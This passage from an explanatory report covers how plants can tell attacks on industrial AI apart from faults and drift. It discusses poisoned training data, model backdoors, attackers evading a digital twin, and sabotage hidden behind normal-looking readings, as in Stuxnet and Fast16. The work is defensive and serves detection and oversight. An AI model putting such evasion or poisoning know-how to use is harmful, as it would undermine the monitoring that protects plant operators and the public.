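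Moving the system to another simulated site showed how much it depends on a well-fitted twin. The new site had different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. Without any adjustment, macro-F1 was 15%, false alarms came about every two days, and the system labelled every alarm an attack. When the researchers refitted the twin to normal data from the new site, without retraining the classifier, macro-F1 rose to 83% and false alarms fell to about one a month.

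So a pump maker could perhaps use one classifier for a whole fleet and fit a separate twin to each pump. But the refit used 60 three-day episodes, or six months of normal operation. Training the classifier took another 800 episodes with known causes, of which about 180 were attacks. An ordinary factory doesn't have that many recorded attacks, so it would have to train on simulated ones.

An attacker who knew the twin evaded detection far more often. The system detected 45% of such attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, and correctly identified only 2%. The 45% is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately made this attacker imperfect.

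### Choosing an action before the cause is certain

Aljumaily and colleagues don't require the system to name one cause before anyone acts. For each possible action a, the system calculates

expected cost(a) = Σ P(c) × cost(c, a),

where P(c) is the probability of cause c. It then recommends the cheapest action. "Compensate" means correcting readings for the weather, "escalate" means calling in the security team, and "review" means asking an analyst to examine the case. The last row shows the expected costs for one set of probabilities.

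| True cause | Probability | Ignore | Maintain | Compensate | Escalate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Fault | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment | 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack | 0.3 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| **Expected cost** | | **23.6** | **16.3** | **16.8** | **5.8** | **3.9** |

The average cost of sending a mechanic is 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.3. A fault is the most likely cause, but this is still about four times the average cost of a review, because a mechanic who treats an attack as wear leaves the attack running.

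If the cause must be either a fault or an attack, then at these costs maintenance is the cheapest response when the probability of an attack is below about 4%. Review is cheapest between about 4% and 56%, and escalation is cheapest above that. In the invented gateway example, the probability of an attack was about 4% before anyone noticed the repeated noise, so sending a mechanic and having an analyst review the case would have had similar expected costs.

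The researchers made up the costs, and the recommendation depends on them. The researchers also assume that an analyst recognizes 95% of attacks. Escalation would become the better choice if the analyst recognized less than about 84%. At 50%, the expected cost of a review would rise from 3.9 to 12.0.

The probabilities also depend on the mix of episodes used to train and calibrate the classifier, 23% of which were attacks. If attacks were 100 times rarer at a real plant, relative to the other causes, the same evidence would give an attack probability of about 0.4% instead of 30%. Maintenance would then have the lowest cost, at about 2.1, compared with 3.0 for a review.

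The next table compares average costs per episode at the main site. The last column is based on an assumed mix of 88% normal, 5% fault, 5% environmental and 2% attack episodes.

| Policy | All four conditions equally common | Mostly normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most likely cause | 8.80 | 1.34 |
| Escalate every alarm | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Choose the cheapest action, without review | 3.74 | 0.95 |
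| Choose the cheapest action, with review | 3.18 | 0.81 |
| Wait six hours, then choose with review | 2.56 | 0.74 |

In the first column, acting on the most likely cause costs twice as much as escalating every alarm, but in the second it costs less. Aljumaily and colleagues also tried 144 combinations of costs, analyst skill and attack frequency, and in each one some version of their cost rule was cheapest. Their lowest attack frequency, 0.5% of three-day episodes, still means one attack every 20 months, and many plants would expect far fewer. The policy with immediate review sends 55% of abnormal episodes to an analyst, so much of the benefit comes from the analysts' work.

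Waiting six hours looks best partly because the calculation assigns no cost to the delay. The researchers estimate that acting immediately is better if an ongoing attack causes more than about 0.23 to 0.50 cost units of damage an hour, which is less than 1% of the cost of a missed attack. A plant could hold back six hours' worth of needles while it investigates the camera station, but a pump with an overheating bearing needs attention sooner.

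Safety checks that don't depend on the cause would help here. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) recommends monitoring safety limits directly, because changed data don't always lead to a failure. A separate temperature switch could stop the pump if it overheated, whether from wear or an attack.

### Drift that somebody has faked

Systems that retrain automatically must also distinguish real changes in the data from faked ones. Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector for this purpose in 2020. They point out that false drift can trigger retraining when nothing has changed or interfere with learning during a real change. An attacker might scatter wrong labels through the data or insert groups of false examples that resemble a genuine new condition.

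The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical data and labels. It calculates the reconstruction error for small batches of examples and reports drift when the trend in that error changes. To limit the effect of false data, it reduces the influence of unusual examples on training and switches off inputs that look like noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five older ones on six artificial and six real data streams. They changed 5% to 25% of the labels or inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 false examples. A classifier used each detector to decide when to adapt. On the paper's robustness score, the new detector averaged 0.82 with wrong labels and 0.75 with groups of false examples, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best older one. In a separate comparison, removing both safeguards halved the average score with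 groups of false examples, from 0.70 to 0.35.

Korycki and Krawczyk's formula defines the score as the share of performance lost, so a high value should be bad, but they treat high values as good. The formula is probably the wrong way round, since they report that accuracy never dropped sharply with their detector, even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

EDDM, one of the older detectors, had the worst average rank in both tests. Nwokoye and colleagues used EDDM when they found no consistent link between drift alarms and the amount of poisoning, so their result may reflect that detector more than drift detection in general.

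The 2020 detector is designed to adapt only to real changes, but it doesn't raise an alarm during an attack. Like Safarov and colleagues' filter for training pictures, it relies on false data being a minority, so a trial batch of 250 needles made from new steel could look like one of the false groups. The simulations also didn't include attackers who adapt to the detector.

Researchers are still working out how such attacks affect a complete system. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks on malware classifiers affect drift detectors differently, so testing the classifier alone is not enough.

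### When the twin receives late data

A twin can also make a healthy plant look faulty or tampered with if its data arrive late. Suppose a tank's level falls by 20 millimetres a minute and the twin uses a ten-minute-old reading as the current level. Its prediction will be about 200 millimetres too high, even though every sensor is working and nobody has tampered with anything.

In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) tested the effect of such delays using recordings from the SWaT and HAI testbeds and data from BATADAL, a simulated water network. They trained a twin on normal operation, then delayed its data by ten time steps. They used a cumulative sum test to check for lasting disagreement between the twin and the plant.

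| Recording | Twin's data | Attacks detected | Average delay, in steps | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | On time | 35 of 35 | 22 | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Late | 35 of 35 | 26 | 1.65% |
| HAI | On time | 48 of 50 | 28 | 0.48% |
| HAI | Late | 49 of 50 | 44 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | On time | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Late | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1.67% |

False alarms increased in all three cases. The detector also found more attacks on HAI and BATADAL, and Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that late data can make attacks easier to see. The false alarm rates suggest that the detector may instead have found more attacks because it raised alarms more often. Each alarm lasts 10 steps, and the detector then blocks new alarms for 50, so a new alarm can start at most once every 60 steps, a rate of 1.67%.

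That is exactly the rate on HAI and BATADAL with late data, and the SWaT rate is close. The detector seems to have been raising false alarms about as often as its settings allowed. This is plausible because, with an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 3 standard deviations, independent random noise alone would trigger an alarm after about ten steps. An alarm that goes off every 60 steps will coincide with any attack that lasts longer than that, whether or not the detector has detected anything.

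The study therefore supports the claim that delays cause false alarms much better than the claim that they help find attacks. It describes missing data but gives no separate results for them, and its method isn't designed to distinguish deviations caused by delays from those caused by attacks. A plant can check for delay more directly by comparing when a sensor took a reading with when the twin received it.

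### Clues from inside the device

Measurements from the computer that runs the model can narrow down the cause further. If the camera station slows down and its predictions become less certain, a high chip temperature suggests overheating, while poor image quality suggests a problem with the lens or camera. If both are normal, the parts it photographs may have changed.

In November 2026, Darvishi's *From Sensors to Silicon* combined six groups of such measurements: sensor health, the model's confidence, processor activity, accelerator and memory activity, power and temperature, and network traffic. The experiments ran on a development board with a camera and a simulated network connection. Darvishi introduced five kinds of disturbance (sensor degradation, changed data, cyber anomalies, hardware faults and overload) separately and together. Each can be present or absent, giving 32 possible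 combinations.

The paper reports results and not only a planned experiment. The system identified the exact combination in 91.8% of test runs, with a macro-F1 of 95%. For one image model, accuracy was 92.7% with all six groups of measurements and 69.8% with only the model's own behaviour. Other tests made the task harder:

| Condition | Exact combination identified |
|---|---|
| One disturbance | 97.0% |
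| Five disturbances at once | 76.4% |
| An image model not used in training | 86.8% |
| Three of the six groups of measurements missing | 78.9% |

The system most often confused hardware faults with overload, in about 4% of cases. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of cases cut the error rate from 8.2% to 3.2%, which again supports sending doubtful cases to a person. Monitoring made the model's calculations take 3.1% longer and use 4.1% more energy, which most camera stations could accommodate.

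These numbers need confirmation, though. Parts of the paper still read like a plan, and Darvishi calls some of the figures provisional. The abstract mentions tests on images, audio and time series, but the results cover only three image models. One measure of the quality of the predicted probabilities is 0.228 both with and without a correction to them that should have changed it.

The "cyber" disturbances were also bursts of traffic, network delays and disruptions to software, not falsified sensor readings. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the system could detect a believable but false bearing temperature. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the part of the chip that does the monitoring. A pump maker could still use such measurements to rule out an overheated processor or a poor connection.

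## Demonstrations on real equipment and recorded cases of sabotage

Factories can already buy tools that look for altered software, firmware and sensor data. In *Protecting Information and System Integrity in Industrial Control System Environments*, Powell, Pease and colleagues (2022) tested several of these tools on real controllers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tested control systems rather than AI models, so the results apply more to the equipment around a model than to the model.

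### Two small plants at NIST

One of the laboratory's two plants simulated the Tennessee Eastman chemical process on a workstation connected to a real PLC, an operator screen and a data archive. In the other, two robot arms carried parts through four simulated machining stations under a PLC's control. The robot cell more closely resembles the camera station.

The researchers assembled four sets of tools, called builds, two for each plant. Each build had a different network monitor: Tenable.ot, Forescout eyeInspect, Dragos or Microsoft's Azure Defender for IoT. These monitors record which devices normally communicate and how, then raise an alert when something deviates. The builds also included a list of programs allowed to run, a file checker, write-protected storage, and an archive called PI Server that can analyse readings as they arrive.

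Eight of the eleven staged scenarios tried to introduce unapproved software or change files, firmware or data:

| Staged change | Tool that responded | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Running or installing an unapproved program | List of allowed programs (Carbon Black or Windows) | Blocked |
| Deleting files on a workstation | File checker (Carbon Black or Wazuh) | Alert |
| Deleting approved master copies from a shared drive | Write-protected disk | Blocked |
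| Loading a changed program into the PLC | Network monitor | Alert |
| Changing the PLC's firmware | Network monitor | Alert |
| Deleting or replacing archived sensor data | Write-protected disk | Blocked |
| Sending out-of-range sensor values | PI Server | Alert |

The other three scenarios involved an infected remote computer, an unauthorized device and an unapproved connection.

Powell and colleagues marked all eleven scenarios as passed and recorded no misses, but these results are weaker evidence than they sound. They say the work was not a comprehensive test or a red-team exercise, in which experts play the attacker and try to get past the defences. Each network monitor faced only one staged change to a PLC program, and a monitor that misses half of such changes would pass a single test half the time. The pass marks also don't give a false alarm rate.

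### What the alerts left open

In the PLC scenario, an authorized user logged in through the approved remote connection and loaded a changed program. The monitors detected the transfer, but NIST acknowledges that someone would still have to check the alert against maintenance records to find out whether the change was approved. The demonstration didn't include this check for either the program or the firmware.

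In the fourth build, the monitor raised its alert because the new program came from a device that wasn't authorized to program the PLC. The alert depended on where the change came from rather than what it did, so a harmful program from the usual engineering workstation could be harder to distinguish from routine work.

The sensor scenario was the easiest to detect because the archive received reactor pressures outside the permitted range, which a fixed limit can catch. The test therefore adds little to the testbed results on believable false readings, which stay within such limits.

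Powell and colleagues tested the file checkers only on deleted files, although an altered file is the greater worry for a model. A tool that compares hashes should detect both, and they state that the checkers raise alerts when local files change.

### What carries over to a factory model

The results for file checkers and protected storage carry over best to AI models, because model weights are stored in ordinary files. In the NIST laboratory, the write-protected drive held approved PLC programs and configuration files. At the camera station, a similar drive could also hold the approved weights, the image-preparation software and the acceptance rules. It wouldn't protect the copy of the weights in working memory.

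A list of allowed programs is less helpful. Model weights are data, so the approved inspection program could load altered weights without any unapproved program running. The list would also have to cover data files.

The PLC alerts would cover the program that drives the reject mechanism and any tolerance stored in the PLC. The protected archive could help with retraining because nobody could alter readings once they were stored, though some might have been false when they were recorded.

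Little of this helps the pump, because its maker usually can't install a monitor on the customer's network.

### Stuxnet and the normal-looking screens

Stuxnet is malicious software aimed at the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. According to journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the US and Israel created it, and it reached machines in Iran in 2007. It interfered with the centrifuges while giving operators false data that made the centrifuges appear to be working properly. This is an example from a real plant of false readings that agree with the model.

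Noise from the machines may have given operators a reason to doubt the display. In NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade describes operators hearing strange noises from the next room while the computer showed normal operation. He wasn't a witness, so his description is better as an illustration than as evidence. But it is plausible, and a microphone with its own recorder would have been independent of the control system.

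Frequent breakdowns also made the damage harder to recognize. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran's centrifuges were so unreliable that the plant had a system for isolating failing machines while the rest kept running. Each isolated centrifuge appeared on the screen as a grey dot. An official press photo from 2008 shows two of these dots, so a third would hardly have caused alarm.

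The clearest public evidence of damage came from international inspectors, who reported on the plant every three months. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, followed one module of 18 cascades, each a group of 164 centrifuges. Twelve cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected the centrifuges in 11 cascades. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

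They cite a normal failure rate of up to 10% a year. With 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak, that is at most about 220 failures in three months, so 1,000 in a similar period would be far too many to be normal. Twenty extra failures would be much harder to notice, because the quarterly count would typically vary by about 15 in either direction even if centrifuges failed independently, and a bad batch of parts would make it vary more. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) makes a similar point about an earlier version of Stuxnet, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

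Output was a poor warning sign. Albright and colleagues report that production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the module had its worst problems.

The inspectors' counts showed a problem but not its cause. Albright and colleagues thought the module might have contained badly made centrifuges, but that didn't explain why the machines took so long to fail. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation with open questions. Three years later, Langner wrote that the problems of 2009 could still, in theory, have had a completely different cause, because outsiders didn't know how many controllers Stuxnet had infected.

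The software went unrecognized for even longer than the damage did. In 2007, someone submitted an early version to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet came to light only after it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would have discovered the stealthier early version without the cruder one that followed.

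### Fast16 and the second computer

The malware Fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations. The security company SentinelOne made it public in April 2026, but its oldest known parts date from about 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies the affected programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers also use to simulate events such as car crashes, and concludes that the malware's makers wanted to disrupt simulations for nuclear weapon design. Iran is the most likely target, but researchers can't rule out other countries.

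Engineers who doubt a result often run the calculation again on another computer. Fast16 defeated this check by spreading to other machines on the same network, so a second computer there would have given the same wrong answer and probably made the engineer trust it more. SentinelOne researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), describe the aim as "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility".

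A known-answer test could easily have missed the tampering too. Fast16 changed only a narrow class of explosives simulations, so a standard crash simulation would have given the correct result. A backdoor in a model is similar in that it changes the output only for certain inputs.

Experts differ somewhat on how noticeable the changes were. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1% to 5% unusual. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the software changed individual values without adjusting everything that depended on them. Both could be right, since the engineers may have seen that the numbers didn't fit together and blamed their own design or the simulation program.

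The users may have blamed the program. Fast16 contained separate rules for up to ten software versions, and its makers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users noticed something odd and went back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted as well. Symantec infers this from the order of the rules and calls the evidence anecdotal. No engineer has publicly confirmed it.

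If it did happen, the older version may have given correct results for a while. That would have been a valuable clue, but easy to mistake for a sign of a bug in the newer version. A factory that restores last month's inspection model and gets better verdicts could make the same mistake. It should keep the replaced files and find out why the results differ before closing the investigation.

It is not known whether the victims ever found fast16. Researchers found it because its name appeared in a US intelligence tool that leaked in 2017. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal that October, and Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019, but he and Vitaly Kamluk worked out what it did only years later. The first public explanation came more than 20 years after the date in the code.

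### Cross-checks that fail together

A cross-check is useful only if the attacker doesn't control both sources. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with a computer. If a second computer independently has the same chance, the chance that both are affected is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if tampering spreads from the first to the second 90% of the time, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Comparing the two would then expose only 10% of the cases where the first was tampered with, instead of 99%.

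Checking a result with a different program doesn't guarantee an independent check either. Fast16 targeted both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, so an engineer who checked one against the other on the same network could have got two wrong answers. The answers might have differed, because Symantec found that the size of the change varied between versions, but two simulation programs rarely agree exactly anyway.

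A physical experiment would have been a much better check, but Albright believes that Iran's weapons research relied on simulations alone at the time, so the engineers would not have had one. Plants that rely heavily on a digital twin have a similar weakness unless they regularly measure the real machine.

For the two running examples, some obvious cross-checks share more than they seem to:

| Cross-check | What both sources share | More independent check |
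|---|---|---|
| Run the needle picture on another station | Network, update server and model file | Run it on an offline computer set up from the approved copy |
| Compare the operator's screen with the archive | Data from the same PLC | Measure the needle by hand |
| Restore an older inspection model | Computer, camera and image preparation | Run the older model on a clean computer and inspect real reference needles |
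| Ask the pump for a second reading | Sensor and chip | Hold a separate thermometer against the bearing |
| Compare the pump with others in the fleet | The last remote update | Keep a few pumps on the previous version for comparison |

An offline computer isn't independent if somebody installed its software from the infected network, and neither is a reference needle that one person can both swap and measure. Plants need to trace each check to its sensor, software, network and staff, and they will probably find some shared dependencies that they can't afford to remove. A check that shares only the electricity supply is still far better than one that shares the PLC.

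Independent sources will still differ slightly, so the plant has to decide in advance how large a difference calls for an investigation. It shouldn't calibrate one source against the other every morning to remove the difference, because a false reading in one would then carry over to the other.

### Why known cases are a poor guide to frequency

Stuxnet altered control software and fast16 altered simulation software. Neither involved an AI model, so they don't show how often anyone tampers with the models in factories and products. Counting publicly known cases wouldn't show this either, because a short list could have several explanations.

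Such tampering may be rare. Symantec describes the specialist knowledge behind fast16 as unusual in any era, and changing a product slightly without anyone noticing requires knowing the process well. Langner, however, argues that attackers don't need a state's resources to copy Stuxnet's general approach. A disgruntled process engineer would already have much of the necessary knowledge.

Attackers also have easier options. Powell and colleagues mention the 2021 ransomware attack on an American oil pipeline, which disrupted operations and led to fuel shortages. Criminals who want a ransom need the victim to notice, so they have little reason to quietly make an inspection model worse. Someone who wants to let bad parts through can alter a tolerance or the reject mechanism instead of the model. These easier options are probably a large part of the explanation for criminals, but a smaller part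 for a competitor or a hostile state.

Victims may keep quiet or play down the damage. In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that his staff had stopped the Stuxnet virus from harming equipment. Within a week, Iran's president admitted problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Inspection data suggested that the damage was much more serious, if Stuxnet caused it. A manufacturer with worried customers has similar reasons to say little about sabotage.

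Finally, staff may record tampering as drift or a fault. Natanz had enough ordinary breakdowns to mask sabotage, and the users of fast16 may have blamed a software version. Investigators can also mistake a fault for sabotage, since most silent alarms are not caused by an attacker. Powell and colleagues describe how a software error disabled alarms before the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, with no attacker involved.

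These explanations can all be true at once, and their effects multiply. If plants noticed 30% of incidents, recognized 30% of those as tampering and made 10% of those public, only 0.9% of incidents, or about one in 110, would become known. Even with 330 incidents, there would be about a 5% chance that none became public. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a short list of public cases doesn't justify assuming that the base rate is near zero, or that it is high.

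A plant can partly test the last explanation by taking, say, 50 past cases that staff closed as drift and comparing the saved model files, thresholds and settings with the approved versions. If all 50 match, and the cases are a fair sample, altered files or settings probably account for less than about 6% of such cases. The comparison can't reveal falsified sensor readings, and it works only if somebody saved the files before repairing or retraining the system.

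## What plant operators do, and what guidance and law ask of them

Few cases of tampering are public, and surveys of plant operators could supply some of the missing evidence. So far, they provide much more information about how plants use AI and how confident their staff feel than about how often anyone tampers with it.

### What plants report about their AI

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed industrial organizations in 2026 about AI in their plants. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports these results:

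| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use or pilot AI for automation, production optimization or process control | 37% of organizations |
| The AI can write data or commands back to control systems | 26% of operational AI deployments |
| Unsure whether it can | Another 26% |
| Very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack | 18% |
| Somewhat confident of this | 55% |

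The article doesn't state how many people answered, so the margins of error are unknown. The SANS Institute scheduled a webcast on the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), for 6 October with its sponsor, the security company OPSWAT, which sells protection against infected USB drives and similar threats. OPSWAT's commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the threat figures, but less so about the figures for how many plants use AI.

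The figures on write access are the most useful ones here because a tampered model with write access can change a temperature without an operator first accepting its advice. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share of deployments with write access is between 26% and 52%. The share is uncertain because such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and SANS found that none of the three suppliers documents whether the combined system can send commands.

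In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller. For an oven, the controller could refuse any setting above 220 degrees, limit changes to 2 degrees a minute, flag anything outside the usual 180 to 200 degrees, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. These checks work whether the bad value comes from an attack, drift or a programming error. But they wouldn't stop a tampered model from choosing 195 degrees when the product needs 185.

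The 18% figure refers to AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI, so it doesn't show how many plants could detect tampering with their own models. In the same survey, 58% said they had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection. Respondents could only report malware they had noticed, and some may have called it adaptive because their tools missed it at first.

A survey by Takepoint Research asked more directly about protecting AI. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that just over a third of respondents had controls against manipulated models, adversarial inputs or compromised suppliers. Only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Nozomi and its co-sponsor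 BlastWave sell industrial security, but that is more likely to make them exaggerate the threat than invent such precise figures on testing.

Manufacturers seem to prepare for accidents more than for attacks. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain AI Risk Remains Under-Governed* reports a survey by the security company Kiteworks in which 63% of manufacturers had human oversight of their AI, the highest share of any sector, but only 7% tested the AI against deliberate attacks. Kiteworks says untested systems "will be compromised", but a survey of current practice can't support that prediction.

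### What the incident surveys count

IBM's annual study of data breaches comes closest to counting attacks on AI. In the 2026 edition, roughly one organization in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those organizations lacked proper access controls. The law firm Alston & Bird says the share reporting an attack rose from 13% to 21% in a year.

But all 602 organizations in the study had suffered a breach, as IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* explains, so 21% is not a rate for industry as a whole. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* lists the most common causes as compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). The costliest attacks, which extracted training data or fed a model hidden instructions, have little in common with making a camera pass bad needles.

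Smart Industry's *AI 'governance gap' persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* describes another Kiteworks survey, of more than 450 professionals in ten industries. Almost two thirds of those whose organizations had deployed AI reported an AI-related incident. That is about three times IBM's share, even though every organization in IBM's sample had been breached. The two surveys must be counting very different things. Smart Industry doesn't break the incidents down by type, so they could be mostly data leaks.

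Counts of physical damage vary just as much. Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor, found only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, reported in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 34% had had an incident in the past year, and 72% of incidents caused downtime. If each affected respondent had one incident, about 170 incidents caused downtime in this sample alone. It seems likely that Waterfall misses most cases and that much of the downtime comes from plants that shut down as a precaution.

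Respondents can't report attacks they didn't see, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that only 13% claimed full visibility of every stage of an attack. They can also mistake a fault for an attack, which would inflate the numbers. None of these surveys gives a separate figure for tampering with inspection or process-control models, so a plant still has no base rate to use in its calculations.

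### What the agencies recommend

CISA and its partner agencies published their joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure, such as water and power companies. A needle factory may not be one of those, but it could follow most of the advice anyway:

| Recommendation | At the camera station |
|---|---|
| Keep a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour | Approved weights, software and settings, with a rule for when to restore them |
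| Log inputs and outputs with the time | All 36 pictures of each needle, the scores and the verdict |
| Give the AI its own identity in the logs | A record that shows whether software or a technician changed a tolerance |
| Put statistical limits on the model's outputs | An alarm when the reject rate leaves its normal range |
| Compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones | A count of how many past alarms had a real cause |
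| Demand disclosure from vendors | A list of software components, the place where the model runs, and a warning if the vendor learns that it can give bad advice |
| Keep a fallback without AI | Inspection by hand, or an older rule-based program |

The agencies suggest setting the limits on outputs with statistical process control, a standard factory method. Suppose a station inspects 5,000 needles a day and normally rejects 2%, or 100. If needles fail independently, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10. Limits three standard deviations from the average would be about 70 and 130 rejects a day, and chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year. The lower limit is easy to overlook because a drop in rejects looks like an improvement.

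Logging every input is hard because, at 2 megabytes a picture, the station would produce 360 gigabytes a day. A plant could keep everything for a week and a random sample for longer, but if tampering went unnoticed for a month, investigators would have only the sample to examine.

Many plants may also struggle to fall back on manual work. In the SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 15% said they could safely run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Help Net Security contrasts this with the answers from security chiefs, who all expected their plants to keep running if the office network failed. Having a person inspect in place of one camera is much easier than running a whole plant without central control. Still, CISA warns that people who rely on AI lose manual skills, so inspectors need regular practice.

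The guidance lists drift and attacks as separate risks but recommends the same operating limits to detect both, and it gives no method for telling them apart. Some of its other advice would help identify the cause, especially the advice to keep logs and to have staff learn to check a model's output with other sensors or their own senses.

The agencies recommend that operators keep refining their models with new plant data to reduce errors. This could make the models worse if that data has been manipulated. The agencies warn about poisoned data, but they don't tell operators to rule out manipulation before retraining.

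### Whether AI needs its own security measures

The agencies argue that AI brings risks that ordinary equipment doesn't have. CISA's examples include manipulated data and models. ExecutiveGov reports that newer NSA guidance describes AI in operational technology as a source of new risks and points of attack.

Some industrial security specialists think existing standards already deal with most of the risk from AI in plants. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants that follow the ISA/IEC 62443 standards should face little risk from embedded AI. Under these standards, engineers divide a plant into zones and permit only listed connections between them, so a model can't communicate outside its zone unless someone has allowed it to. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes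 control equipment, says in the same article that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty partly disagrees and wants plants to validate outside models and plug-ins before installing them.

IBM's breach data seem to support Reynolds and Coffey. The better evidence is the common causes of the attacks on AI, since zone rules would block many compromised interfaces and careless cloud connections. Proper access controls were also missing in 92% of the attacks, but if 90% of organizations without such an attack lacked them too, the 92% would be almost no evidence that controls prevent attacks.

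Zone rules control who may connect to what, but they don't show whether the data sent over a permitted connection are true. At the camera station, they would keep someone on the office network from replacing the model file, but they wouldn't prevent a scratched lens, wrong labels from an authorized employee, or a backdoor in a model that the vendor delivers through the approved channel. Zone rules suit the pump even less, because its maker doesn't control the customer's zones.

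So Reynolds is probably right about where an ordinary factory should start, but too optimistic about how much risk remains. Reference needles, independently checked labels and a saved copy of the approved model are simple extra measures that would cover much of that risk at a camera station. In Food Engineering, Lauren Blocker, also of Rockwell, recommends a check that should suit both sides: comparing unexpected changes in settings or process values with network and computer logs, to distinguish normal maintenance from an attack.

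### What EU law requires

Three European Union laws deal with tampering, mainly through duties on manufacturers. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on machine safety. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers products with software that connect to a device or network. The AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems.

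| Law | Duties on detecting or recording tampering | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to their software or its configuration. A log must cover new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products must protect data, programs and settings from unauthorized changes, report corruption, and record relevant access and changes. | 11 December 2027 |
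| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers must give a first warning of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents within 24 hours. | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems must log events automatically. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial inputs. | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |

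The AI Act has the most specific wording on poisoned data and adversarial inputs, but it no longer applies directly to most AI in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers feared overlaps if the two laws applied together. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the EU will write the main technical requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation instead.

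The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that AI that only assists users or optimizes performance isn't automatically high-risk, as long as its failure doesn't endanger health or safety. A camera that stops a press when it sees a hand would probably count as high-risk, while one that only sorts needles probably would not.

Even manufacturers who want to comply early have few standards to follow. By October 2026, the EU had published one harmonized standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. So there is no agreed test for whether a system detects poisoning well enough.

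The pump's maker has more to do than the camera's operator. If the pump connects to a network, it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. From December 2027, the maker would struggle to justify selling a new pump that accepts unauthenticated model updates. In its 24-hour warning of a severe incident, the maker must also state whether it suspects a malicious act. It doesn't need proof, which helps because the cause is often still unclear that early.

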